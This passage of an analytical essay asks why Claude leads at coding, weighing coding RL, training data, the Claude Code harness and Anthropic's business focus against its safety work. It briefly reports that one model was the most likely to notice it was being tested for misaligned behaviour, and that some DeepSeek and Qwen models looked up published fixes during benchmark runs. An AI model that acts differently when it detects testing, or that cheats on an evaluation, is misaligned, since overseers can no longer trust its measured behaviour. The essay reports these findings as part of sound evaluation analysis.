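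Ho and colleagues found what they call "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code. They looked for benchmarks where models did better or worse than their overall ability predicted. Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. I expect a general virtue such as careful instruction-following to help on most benchmarks, so a strength this specific looks more like the result of training on programming. However, long programming tasks may demand more care than the other benchmarks.

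### The models of 2026

This way of dividing credit only works while the loss stands still, and in 2026 it fell again.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, the index rose by 38.9 points and the loss fell by 0.042. Both stages of training must have contributed, but there is no reliable way to convert loss into index points and work out how much each contributed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. 机器之心 reports that Epoch's index did not speed up nearly as much.

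Anthropic's charts contain one more pair of models with almost the same loss. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8, and Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher. This is consistent with post-training still raising scores, but the gap is not much larger than the usual error on these scores. The clear result for the three Sonnets therefore applies to a period that ended in February 2025, and most of what people now admire about Claude's coding came later.

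Kaplan's post also includes a comparison that should worry anyone who argues from the fact that capable models tend to be well behaved. Four models, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to the large Fable 5.2, went through post-training at the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, they scored as follows:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
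| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan interprets this to mean that a more capable pretrained model generalises better from alignment training. If he is right, good behaviour and good coding can appear together because both depend on pretraining, even if neither helps the other. He considers the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

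### Why programming suits reinforcement learning

The supply of ready-made exercises is a large part of the answer. Programmers on sites such as GitHub have already recorded millions of problems, together with the fix for each and often a test that proves the fix works. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public project, turns these records into training tasks:

1. Start with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects whose licences allow reuse.
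2. Keep the changes that solved a clearly described problem, that the project accepted, and that added or altered tests.
3. Have a language model read each project's files and write instructions for installing it.
4. Run the tests before and after the human fix. Keep the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing that used to work breaks.

This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about 5% of the original changes. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of the same code by planting bugs in it. It asks a model to introduce subtle errors, automatically removes loops or swaps branches, reverses old fixes, or combines several bugs into one harder task. It keeps a bug only if it makes an existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel think the large companies use both approaches.

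Tasks must also be of the right difficulty. Because training compares attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing if they all pass or all fail. If a model solves a task with probability p and makes n attempts, the chance of getting both passes and failures is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of producing a useful mixture of successes and failures, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and heard that developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once about 70% of attempts succeed. Hard tasks are therefore expensive even when the grader costs almost nothing to run, and a company has to keep finding new ones as its model improves.

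Most office work lacks these advantages. To train a model to use a website, someone has to build a copy of it, which costs about $20,000 for a simple site and perhaps $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Mathematics is cheaper than either, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said it transfers less well to other abilities.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the pattern one would expect if RL were driving progress. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of ability when reasoning models arrived, and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which also involves writing code but gives the model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have been training their models. If a broad improvement in conduct or instruction-following had driven the gains,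 it should have helped on WeirdML too. Epoch warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

### Open models trained on coding tasks

Companies rarely publish how much coding RL improves a model. Researchers working with open models do, and their experiments change the coding training but not the alignment training.

Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on its own successful attempts at programming tasks raised its score to 20%, and reinforcement learning on programming tasks then raised it to 39%. No stronger model supplied examples, so the gain can't have been copied from a model like Claude.

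The first step was largely meant to teach the model to follow instructions and use the tools in the right format. Advocates of safety research often say that alignment training teaches a coding agent to follow instructions. Here the researchers taught this using a model's own successful coding attempts, and the step accounted for 9 of the 28 points.

*DeepSWE* (Luo, Jain and colleagues, 2025) skipped that step and used reinforcement learning alone. The team trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 programming tasks for six days on 64 high-end chips. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 20 points, to 42.2%.

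| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues: own successful attempts | 11% | 20% |
| Golubev and colleagues: reinforcement learning | 20% | 39% |
| DeepSWE: reinforcement learning | about 22% | 42.2% |

These are large gains for small academic-scale projects, and neither used any new safety method. They are the clearest public evidence that coding data and RL can account for most of the improvement needed to turn a chatbot into a coding agent. But both Qwen models had already been through Alibaba's post-training, including preference training, so the experiments don't show whether the same RL would have worked as well on a model without it. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they measure the effect of adding coding RL to a model that already has some safety work. There is no matching experiment that starts from a model with neither safety work nor coding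 RL.

These projects also scored well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reached 62.3% on the same benchmark months earlier, though with a different harness. A better pretrained model, more tasks and better graders are all obvious possible explanations for the gap.

### How much coding RL Anthropic does

Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post, but people in the industry use the word "environment" loosely. A copy of a spreadsheet program may be one environment with hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains a single task. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with far less money, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. We don't know how many tasks Anthropic's environments contain, so we can't say that it has more tasks than its rivals.

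The spending estimates are just as hard to use. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year. The figures differ by a factor of at least ten, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is a plan and the second is an outsider's estimate for part of the market.

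Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, the larger figure of $1 billion would buy roughly 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mechanize, a vendor, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so using them all would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. Some of the $1 billion would presumably go to expensive copies of business software or exclusive contracts instead.

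Wing calls Anthropic the largest single buyer of coding and computer-use environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on training data overall, but across a wider range of projects. They also believe that Google used little computing for Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training, probably under 5% of the amount it used for pretraining. These claims are consistent if Anthropic concentrated a smaller budget on code. They are some of the best support for the idea that RL explains Claude's lead, but they rest on estimates by an analyst firm and an investor.

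Raw computing power looks like a less promising explanation. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the best available at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed the figure was higher. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but adds that computing power may still be the most important resource for research, because experiments and synthetic data also need it. "Algorithms" could include a better grader that came out of safety research, so his statement weakens the case for computing power but doesn't support any particular alternative.

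### Code, purchased tasks and user sessions

Coding data is only partly separate from RL as a cause of coding strength. Barber and Denain report that developers also use successful RL attempts as examples in a training stage between pretraining and RL. The same environment can therefore improve a model both through RL and as a source of training text, so crediting both "RL" and "data" in full would count its contribution twice.

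Code in pretraining probably explains more of how well Claude codes than of why it codes better than other models. Any company can download public code, though not private code. Kourabi and Patel contrast pretraining, where everyone had access to the same data, with RL, where each company has to build or buy its own. They believe demand for private code is now high enough for companies to acquire failed startups just to get it and turn it into new RL environments.

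Purchased tasks can give a company an advantage if it is the only buyer. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive environments cost four or five times as much as shared ones. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and signs exclusive contracts, which would keep at least some of its tasks away from rivals. Much of the market is shared, though. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the data company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

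The third source is the people who use Claude to program. Their sessions contain real tasks and mistakes, and often a clear sign of whether the user accepted the result. Kourabi and Patel think this kind of data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, to train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic could train on their new chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. If they allow it, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not cover business plans or companies that use Claude through its API.

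Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 all came out before Anthropic could train on ordinary consumer sessions in this way, so those sessions can't explain how Claude first gained its reputation for coding. Later models may have benefited, but the exclusion of business customers is a major limit because Anthropic earns so much of its money from them. Anthropic can still use those customers' complaints to build or buy tasks that resemble their work, which would give it much of the value of their sessions without training on them.

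## Separating the model from Claude Code and other tools

Many programmers know Claude through Claude Code, so some of what they admire may come from the software around the model. If that software explains Claude's lead, the lead should shrink or disappear when Claude and its rivals all run in the same software.

### What a harness does during a coding task

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on dates in February. The harness and the model work through the job roughly like this:

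1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the bug report.
2. The model replies with a request, such as a search for the code that handles dates. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation.
3. The model asks to read a file and change a line. Claude Code has special tools for this. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, has only a command line, so the model has to edit files by typing commands.
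4. The model asks to run the tests. If one fails, the harness returns the error message and the model tries another fix.
5. The conversation grows with every step, and the harness sends all of it again each time. When it gets too long for the model to take in at once, Claude Code shortens the history automatically. mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so the attempt ends there.
6. If a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue. Some harnesses also make several attempts at the whole job and choose one.

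*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the first of these steps. The instructions and tool descriptions came to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source harness OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. On hard tasks, one model averaged 88 steps in Claude Code and 55 in OpenCode.

Small details of a harness can affect a model's score. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when its reply is cut off by the length limit. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on 447 tasks, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. Raising the length limit on the affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the cut-offs caused part of the gap, though chance could explain a rise of that size.

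### Splitting a score between model and harness

To separate the two, researchers run several models in several harnesses and split each score into parts:

score = μ + α + β + γ

Here μ is the average of all the scores, α is the model effect (how far the model's average is from μ), and β is the harness effect, calculated the same way. The interaction, γ, is what remains, and it shows whether a model does unusually well or badly in a particular harness.

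Liu and Han's results are a real example. The table shows the share of 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of two models solved, averaged where there were repeated runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 82.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2% | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| Average | 66.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |

- Model effect: 81.5 − 65.2 = 16.3 points for Opus, and the same amount below average for DeepSeek.
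- Harness effect: 66.5 − 65.2 = 1.3 points for Claude Code, and the same amount below average for mini-SWE-agent.
- Interaction: the two effects predict 65.2 + 16.3 + 1.3 = 82.8% for Opus in Claude Code. It scored about 2 points less.

Claude Code appears to have raised the DeepSeek model's score by 6.7 points and lowered Claude's by 1.5. But one task is worth 2.2 points, and the margins of error on both differences include zero, which leaves the gap between the models as the only clear result.

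*MedicalHarness* (2026) applies the same kind of split to medical tasks. It counts both the harness effect and the interaction as the harness's share of the variation in scores. Applying its calculation, which uses squared effects, to the figures here gives a share of (1.3² + 2.0²) / (16.3² + 1.3² + 2.0²), or about 2%.

That figure is low partly because the models differ widely in ability. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed only in their training. Averaged over four harnesses, the best and worst versions were 0.91 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses were 7.13 points apart. The harness can easily decide which of two good models ranks higher, even if it hardly matters when comparing a strong model with a weak one. The lead question is about good models, so the harness's small share of the differences across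 a whole leaderboard doesn't settle it.

### Leaderboards and repeated runs

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this split to two public leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, from compiling software to breaking codes. The table shows how much of the variation in ability comes from the model, the harness and the particular pairing of the two.

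| Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% in the first row is unreliable. Of the 111 models on that leaderboard, 93 appear in only one harness, so nobody can tell whether a good score for one of them is due to the model or the harness. The overlapping runs include only models that appear in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models. They give a better estimate, but there are few of them on SWE-bench Verified, and the harness share there could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The teams submitting runs also choose which model to put in which harness, so these figures describe the leaderboards and don't prove cause and effect.

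Each leaderboard includes many runs in one plain harness, mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models from their Terminal-Bench runs in other harnesses, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' results in Terminus 2. Models that do well in elaborate harnesses therefore mostly do well in a plain one, although models with similar scores can still swap places. On SWE-bench Verified, 2 of 15 pairs of models swapped places between harnesses, and the scores in both pairs were close.

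Other studies found larger effects. Liu and Han cite one in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread reflects how well the researchers had connected each harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

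Even an 8-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Liu and Han therefore compared each change of harness with a simple rerun. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of results, as did switching the harness, while switching the model changed 26%.

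They also ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the easier tasks. Across the 391 it completed in all three harnesses, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's advantage of about 2 points could be chance, with a plausible range of roughly 0 to 4 points. A model that already solves more than 90% of the tasks has little room to benefit from a better tool. However, Claude Code also gave it no advantage on the hard tasks, where it had more room to improve.

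### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, rather than from better models. It criticises METR for testing models only in its own harness, which it describes as almost certainly worse.

METR (2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, on the same kinds of tasks it had already given them in its two usual general-purpose harnesses. Opus 4.5 had run in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 had run in Triframe, which has the model generate several possible actions, rate them and carry out only the best.

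METR repeatedly resampled its results and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

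In a comment under the essay, its author admitted to missing METR's test and called the result really surprising. METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests leave the agent to work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that the typical session had about four exchanges and that each instruction led to around ten actions by Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do. A tool that makes it easy to correct Claude halfway through a job could be very valuable to programmers without raising any of the benchmark scores described here, which limits every comparison based on them.

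### When only Claude Code changed

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products. The models had not changed, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the episode is a natural experiment on the effect of the tool.

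| Dates in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Slightly worse results in internal tests |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| April 16 to April 20 | New instructions limited the length of Claude's messages | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

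The length limits are the clearest case because Anthropic later removed individual lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each. The 3% drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode 2.0, so a badly chosen sentence in the instructions could plausibly erase a good part of a lead that size.

The episode also shows that tests can easily miss a harness effect. Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks without finding a problem, and found the drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. Users noticed the deleted reasoning before Anthropic could reproduce it. A null result on 45 or even 500 short tasks doesn't prove that two harnesses are equally good to work with.

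But a fault that makes Claude Code worse is weak evidence of how much a good harness improves on an ordinary one. Comparing versions of Claude Code is more useful. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release from September 2025 and in one about a year newer. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in the old release and 35 or 36 in the new one. The old release also cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default. This suggests that a year of work on Claude Code added little, if anything, to what Opus 5 could do alone, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points.

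### Settings that look like harness effects

One of the three changes to Claude Code lowered its default effort, and unequal effort settings are a common mistake in harness comparisons. If Claude runs at high effort in its own harness and medium effort in a plain one, the comparison measures the extra computation as well as the tool. Liu and Han set the effort to high in all three harnesses for Opus 5.5. Token budgets need the same care, as in METR's 32-million-token check.

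Repeated attempts can make an even bigger difference. Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time. If the harness makes three independent attempts and can always recognise a correct one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, without any change in the model. Bulut notes that leaderboard labels can hide differences in the number of attempts.

Internet access can distort the results too. Liu and Han found that in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445 (0.9%). These runs would have understated Claude's lead over those models, so the researchers discarded them and cut off the network.

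Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the test machines with the most and the least resources. Faulty tasks are less of a problem for rankings. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Fixing them raised some scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the agents' ranking.

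Companies that sell a harness have a reason to publish comparisons that favor it. Zhipu AI, for example, advertises that its harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code when both run Zhipu's model. Liu and Han calculate that running each harness once on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

### Training a model inside its own harness

Running every model in the same harness removes the help Claude gets from Claude Code while it works, but not anything Claude may have learned from Claude Code during training. If Anthropic trains Claude on tasks inside Claude Code, the tool could have improved the model, and anyone comparing models in the same harness would credit that improvement to the model.

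Anthropic writes that it adjusts Claude Code to each new model before release. It doesn't confirm in that account that it also does the reverse and trains Claude inside Claude Code, but doing so would be natural, since training in the harness that customers use prepares the model for their work.

Experiments on other models show that this kind of training can make a model's performance depend on its harness. *LEGO-RL* (2026) tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model made by further training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It scored 3.4 points higher than the original model in Claude Code, the harness its developers had used to report their results, but 0.4 points lower in another harness, OpenHands. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model while a second model revised its tools. The combination scored 9.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified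 than the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning in a fixed harness. Removing the revised tools afterwards lowered scores by up to 7.7 points.

Claude doesn't seem to depend on its harness in this way. Opus 5.5 did as well on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode as in Claude Code. Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, and Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 of the 45 tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 normally. When they removed the command line instead, Opus 5 solved 34. Either Anthropic's training didn't rely much on Claude Code, or the skills Claude learned in Claude Code carry over to other tools.

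If the second possibility is right, Claude Code could be an important cause of Claude's strength even though removing it from the finished product changes nothing. To find out which possibility is right, Anthropic would have to train one copy of a model in Claude Code and another in a plain harness, using the same tasks and computing power, and then test both copies in both harnesses. If the copy trained in Claude Code did better in both, Claude Code would deserve credit for the difference.

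### How much of the lead survives in a common harness

Most of Claude's coding lead probably comes from the model itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the public models on SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, months before Anthropic released Claude Code, so Claude Code can't explain how the lead began. Harnesses from other companies still affected the size of the lead. In one made by the software company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 26%, according to Bulut. GPT-4o solved 38% to 39% in two other harnesses, while 53% was Claude's best result in any harness compared. Claude's best result is about 15 points above GPT-4o's scores in those two harnesses, compared with the 27-point gap in EPAM's.

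The best evidence from 2026 is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks about twice as long as those GPT-5.2 could complete. METR makes most of these measurements in its own harnesses, and had found that Claude Code gave the previous Opus no advantage. The estimate was very uncertain, but there is little reason to think Claude Code produced the lead.

For the newest models, only a rough calculation is possible, because Liu and Han's study included no OpenAI or Google models. Claude Code may have added 2 points to Opus 5.5's score on the easier SWE-bench tasks. If it adds as much to Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra gains nothing from its own harness, Codex, Claude's lead in a common harness would be 4.3 points instead of 6.3. If Claude Code adds 4 points, the top of the plausible range, the lead would be 2.3 points. If Codex helps Astra as much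 as Claude Code helps Claude, the lead would stay at 6.3 points.

A direct test would run both models several times in Claude Code, Codex and a plain harness, with equal effort and budgets. It would also need tasks that last for days. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found that how a harness manages the conversation made a large difference when space in the context window was short, but little difference on two standard benchmarks when there was plenty. If Claude Code gives Claude an advantage that the shorter tests have missed, it is most likely to appear on long tasks, because they fill the context window.

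## Commercial focus, safety reputation and comparisons between laboratories

Researchers can measure how much Claude's file-editing tools matter by removing them, but they can't rerun Anthropic's history without its business customers or its reputation for safety. Two weaker tests are to check whether a proposed cause came before its effect and to compare companies that made different choices.

### How Anthropic came to focus on coding

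*拆解Anthropic* (Celia, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese newsletter 海外独角兽, traces Anthropic's focus on coding to 2021, when the company was struggling to raise money and needed one field in which to prove it had a business. Its head of growth has described seeing a memo from that year in which a co-founder argued for coding. The plan was to train a better coding model, sell it, learn from customers' work on real software, and use those lessons to train the next model.

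Investors then offered more money, and Anthropic set the plan aside to build a general model. It turned to business customers only after ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022 and gave OpenAI the consumer market. Anthropic began to work deliberately on coding while training Claude 3, and decided to do more because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well received.

*Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that at the start the founders "didn’t have any idea about how we would make money". A memo from 2021 doesn't contradict that, and coding looks more like an early idea that Anthropic came back to than a strategy it followed throughout.

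In making this choice, Anthropic largely gave up on consumers. By late 2025, Claude had tens of millions of individual users, while OpenAI had 800 million weekly users. Anthropic also put little effort into models that handle images, sound and video, which may be why several Claude models did worse than expected on the image benchmark GeoBench.

The yearly revenue figures below come from *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the S-1. ChatGPT wrote the summary, but its total for the first half of 2026 matches the one in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

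| Period | Steps | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Focus on business customers | $41 million |
| 2024 | Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $386 million |
| 2025 | Claude Code | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Cowork (an agent for office work), Fable 5 | $16.3 billion |

Claude's reputation for coding dates from the middle of 2024, when Anthropic's business was still tiny. Its customers paid $41 million in all of 2023, which can't have funded the model that earned that reputation, and they can't have taught Anthropic very much either. But Anthropic had decided to sell to businesses before it first took the lead in coding, and nearly all of its customers came afterwards.

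Timing also counts against safety research as a full explanation. Anthropic had published alignment experiments since 2021, but its coding record starts three years later, soon after it began deliberate work on coding. Advocates of safety research could reply that alignment training helped only the larger models in the 2022 experiments, so the benefit may not have appeared until models were large enough. That is possible, but part of the credit would then belong to model size.

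Celia's technical explanation is less convincing than the dates. It attributes much of Claude's progress to solid pretraining and describes Anthropic as a company that never put much emphasis on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures are evidence against this for the period when Claude became known for coding, since the three Sonnets gained about 10 index points with no change in pretraining loss.

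### What the customers gave back

Anthropic's later revenue could have paid for better coding models. In the first half of 2025, the company took in $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, so investors covered the difference. A year later, computing cost $8.95 billion and revenue was $16.3 billion, nearly enough to cover all operating expenses. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so customers have paid for a large part of its growth.

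More money doesn't always lead to more training. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud companies were willing to supply. Much of the computing power it buys goes to answering customers' requests rather than training new models.

Demand may have mattered as much as money. About 80% of revenue in early 2026 depended on how much customers used Claude, so a disappointing model would quickly reduce revenue. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-programmers at business customers spend less than $75 a month on average. More than 1,900 customers each bring in at least $1 million a year, so most of the heavy use must come from elsewhere, presumably from programmers and from software that companies have built on Claude. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to focus its next improvement on coding.

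This loop can help explain why Claude stayed strong in 2025 and 2026. It is hard to say how much the loop helped, because Anthropic's revenue, computing power, training tasks and safety staff all grew in the same two years.

Claims about Anthropic's commercial success need care when used as evidence about coding. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* puts the company ahead of OpenAI in the race for business "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers", but offers no evidence that this focus improved the model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, but a company's valuation doesn't measure how well its models code.

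The most quoted market-share figures come from Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic and benefits if the company seems to be winning. Its 2025 survey put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. OpenAI disputes this and points to its more than 1 million business customers, compared with about 300,000 for Anthropic. Both claims could be true, because customer counts don't measure spending.

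Kahn also cites figures that the two companies gave investors in mid-2025, which put revenue from selling direct access to their models at $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI. These must be forecasts or annualised rates, because Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of that year was $1.16 billion. They are still better evidence than the survey, and they suggest the two companies were about level.

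### Contracts, staff and the will to compete

Safety might have helped Claude's coding by winning contracts that paid for more coding tasks and computing power, even if it didn't improve any training method. Amodei told Kahn that his company had found "synergies" between safety work and building models for businesses, which "value trust and reliability". An executive at the business software company Salesforce said its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

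Programmers seem to have chosen Claude for its coding ability. Figma, a design software company, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models but chose Claude for a tool that writes working apps, because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely by doing better than its rivals at tasks those customers care about, above all coding.

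Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with Anthropic's models being worse in practice than OpenAI's. Anthropic's reputation for safety presumably changed much less over those months than the quality gap did, so the slowdown is rough evidence that customers were mostly buying quality. Other possible explanations include a seasonal dip, problems with how Fable retains customers' data, and the difficulty of more than doubling sales every quarter.

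A sense of mission could also help Anthropic attract and keep good engineers. Celia gives retention figures for 2021 to 2023. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. For every person who left Anthropic for OpenAI, 8.2 moved the other way, and the ratio with Google DeepMind was 10.6 to 1.

Those figures don't show why people stayed. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, so the 80% describes a small group, and many of them held shares in a company whose value was rising quickly. Better evidence comes from a later period, when Meta was recruiting AI researchers with very large offers and Anthropic refused to raise pay to match. By Celia's account, Anthropic lost two people, both former Meta employees, while OpenAI lost dozens.

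Celia also suggests how such loyalty might help with coding. Building a good coding agent takes a lot of dull work, such as cleaning data. According to Celia, OpenAI's leading researchers would rather do original research, while Anthropic can get hundreds of people to do the dull work because they care about the mission and less about personal credit. This explanation is plausible and would fit the pattern Celia describes, in which Claude does better on everyday agent tasks and OpenAI's models do better on competition problems. But it comes from conversations with insiders, and nobody has measured the effect.

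The technology business writer Ben Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business". People who worry about AI might normally hesitate to build stronger models or compete for customers, but they can do both with a clear conscience if they are convinced that the world is safer with Anthropic leading AI development. The company's legal form supports this way of thinking, since its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to weigh stockholders' profits against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

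Thompson's argument could explain how a company full of worried people competes as hard as any other. It is less useful for explaining a lead, because OpenAI, Google and xAI compete hard too. Thompson describes the pressure they all face, since a laboratory whose models are no better than free ones may never recover their cost.

### What caution has cost

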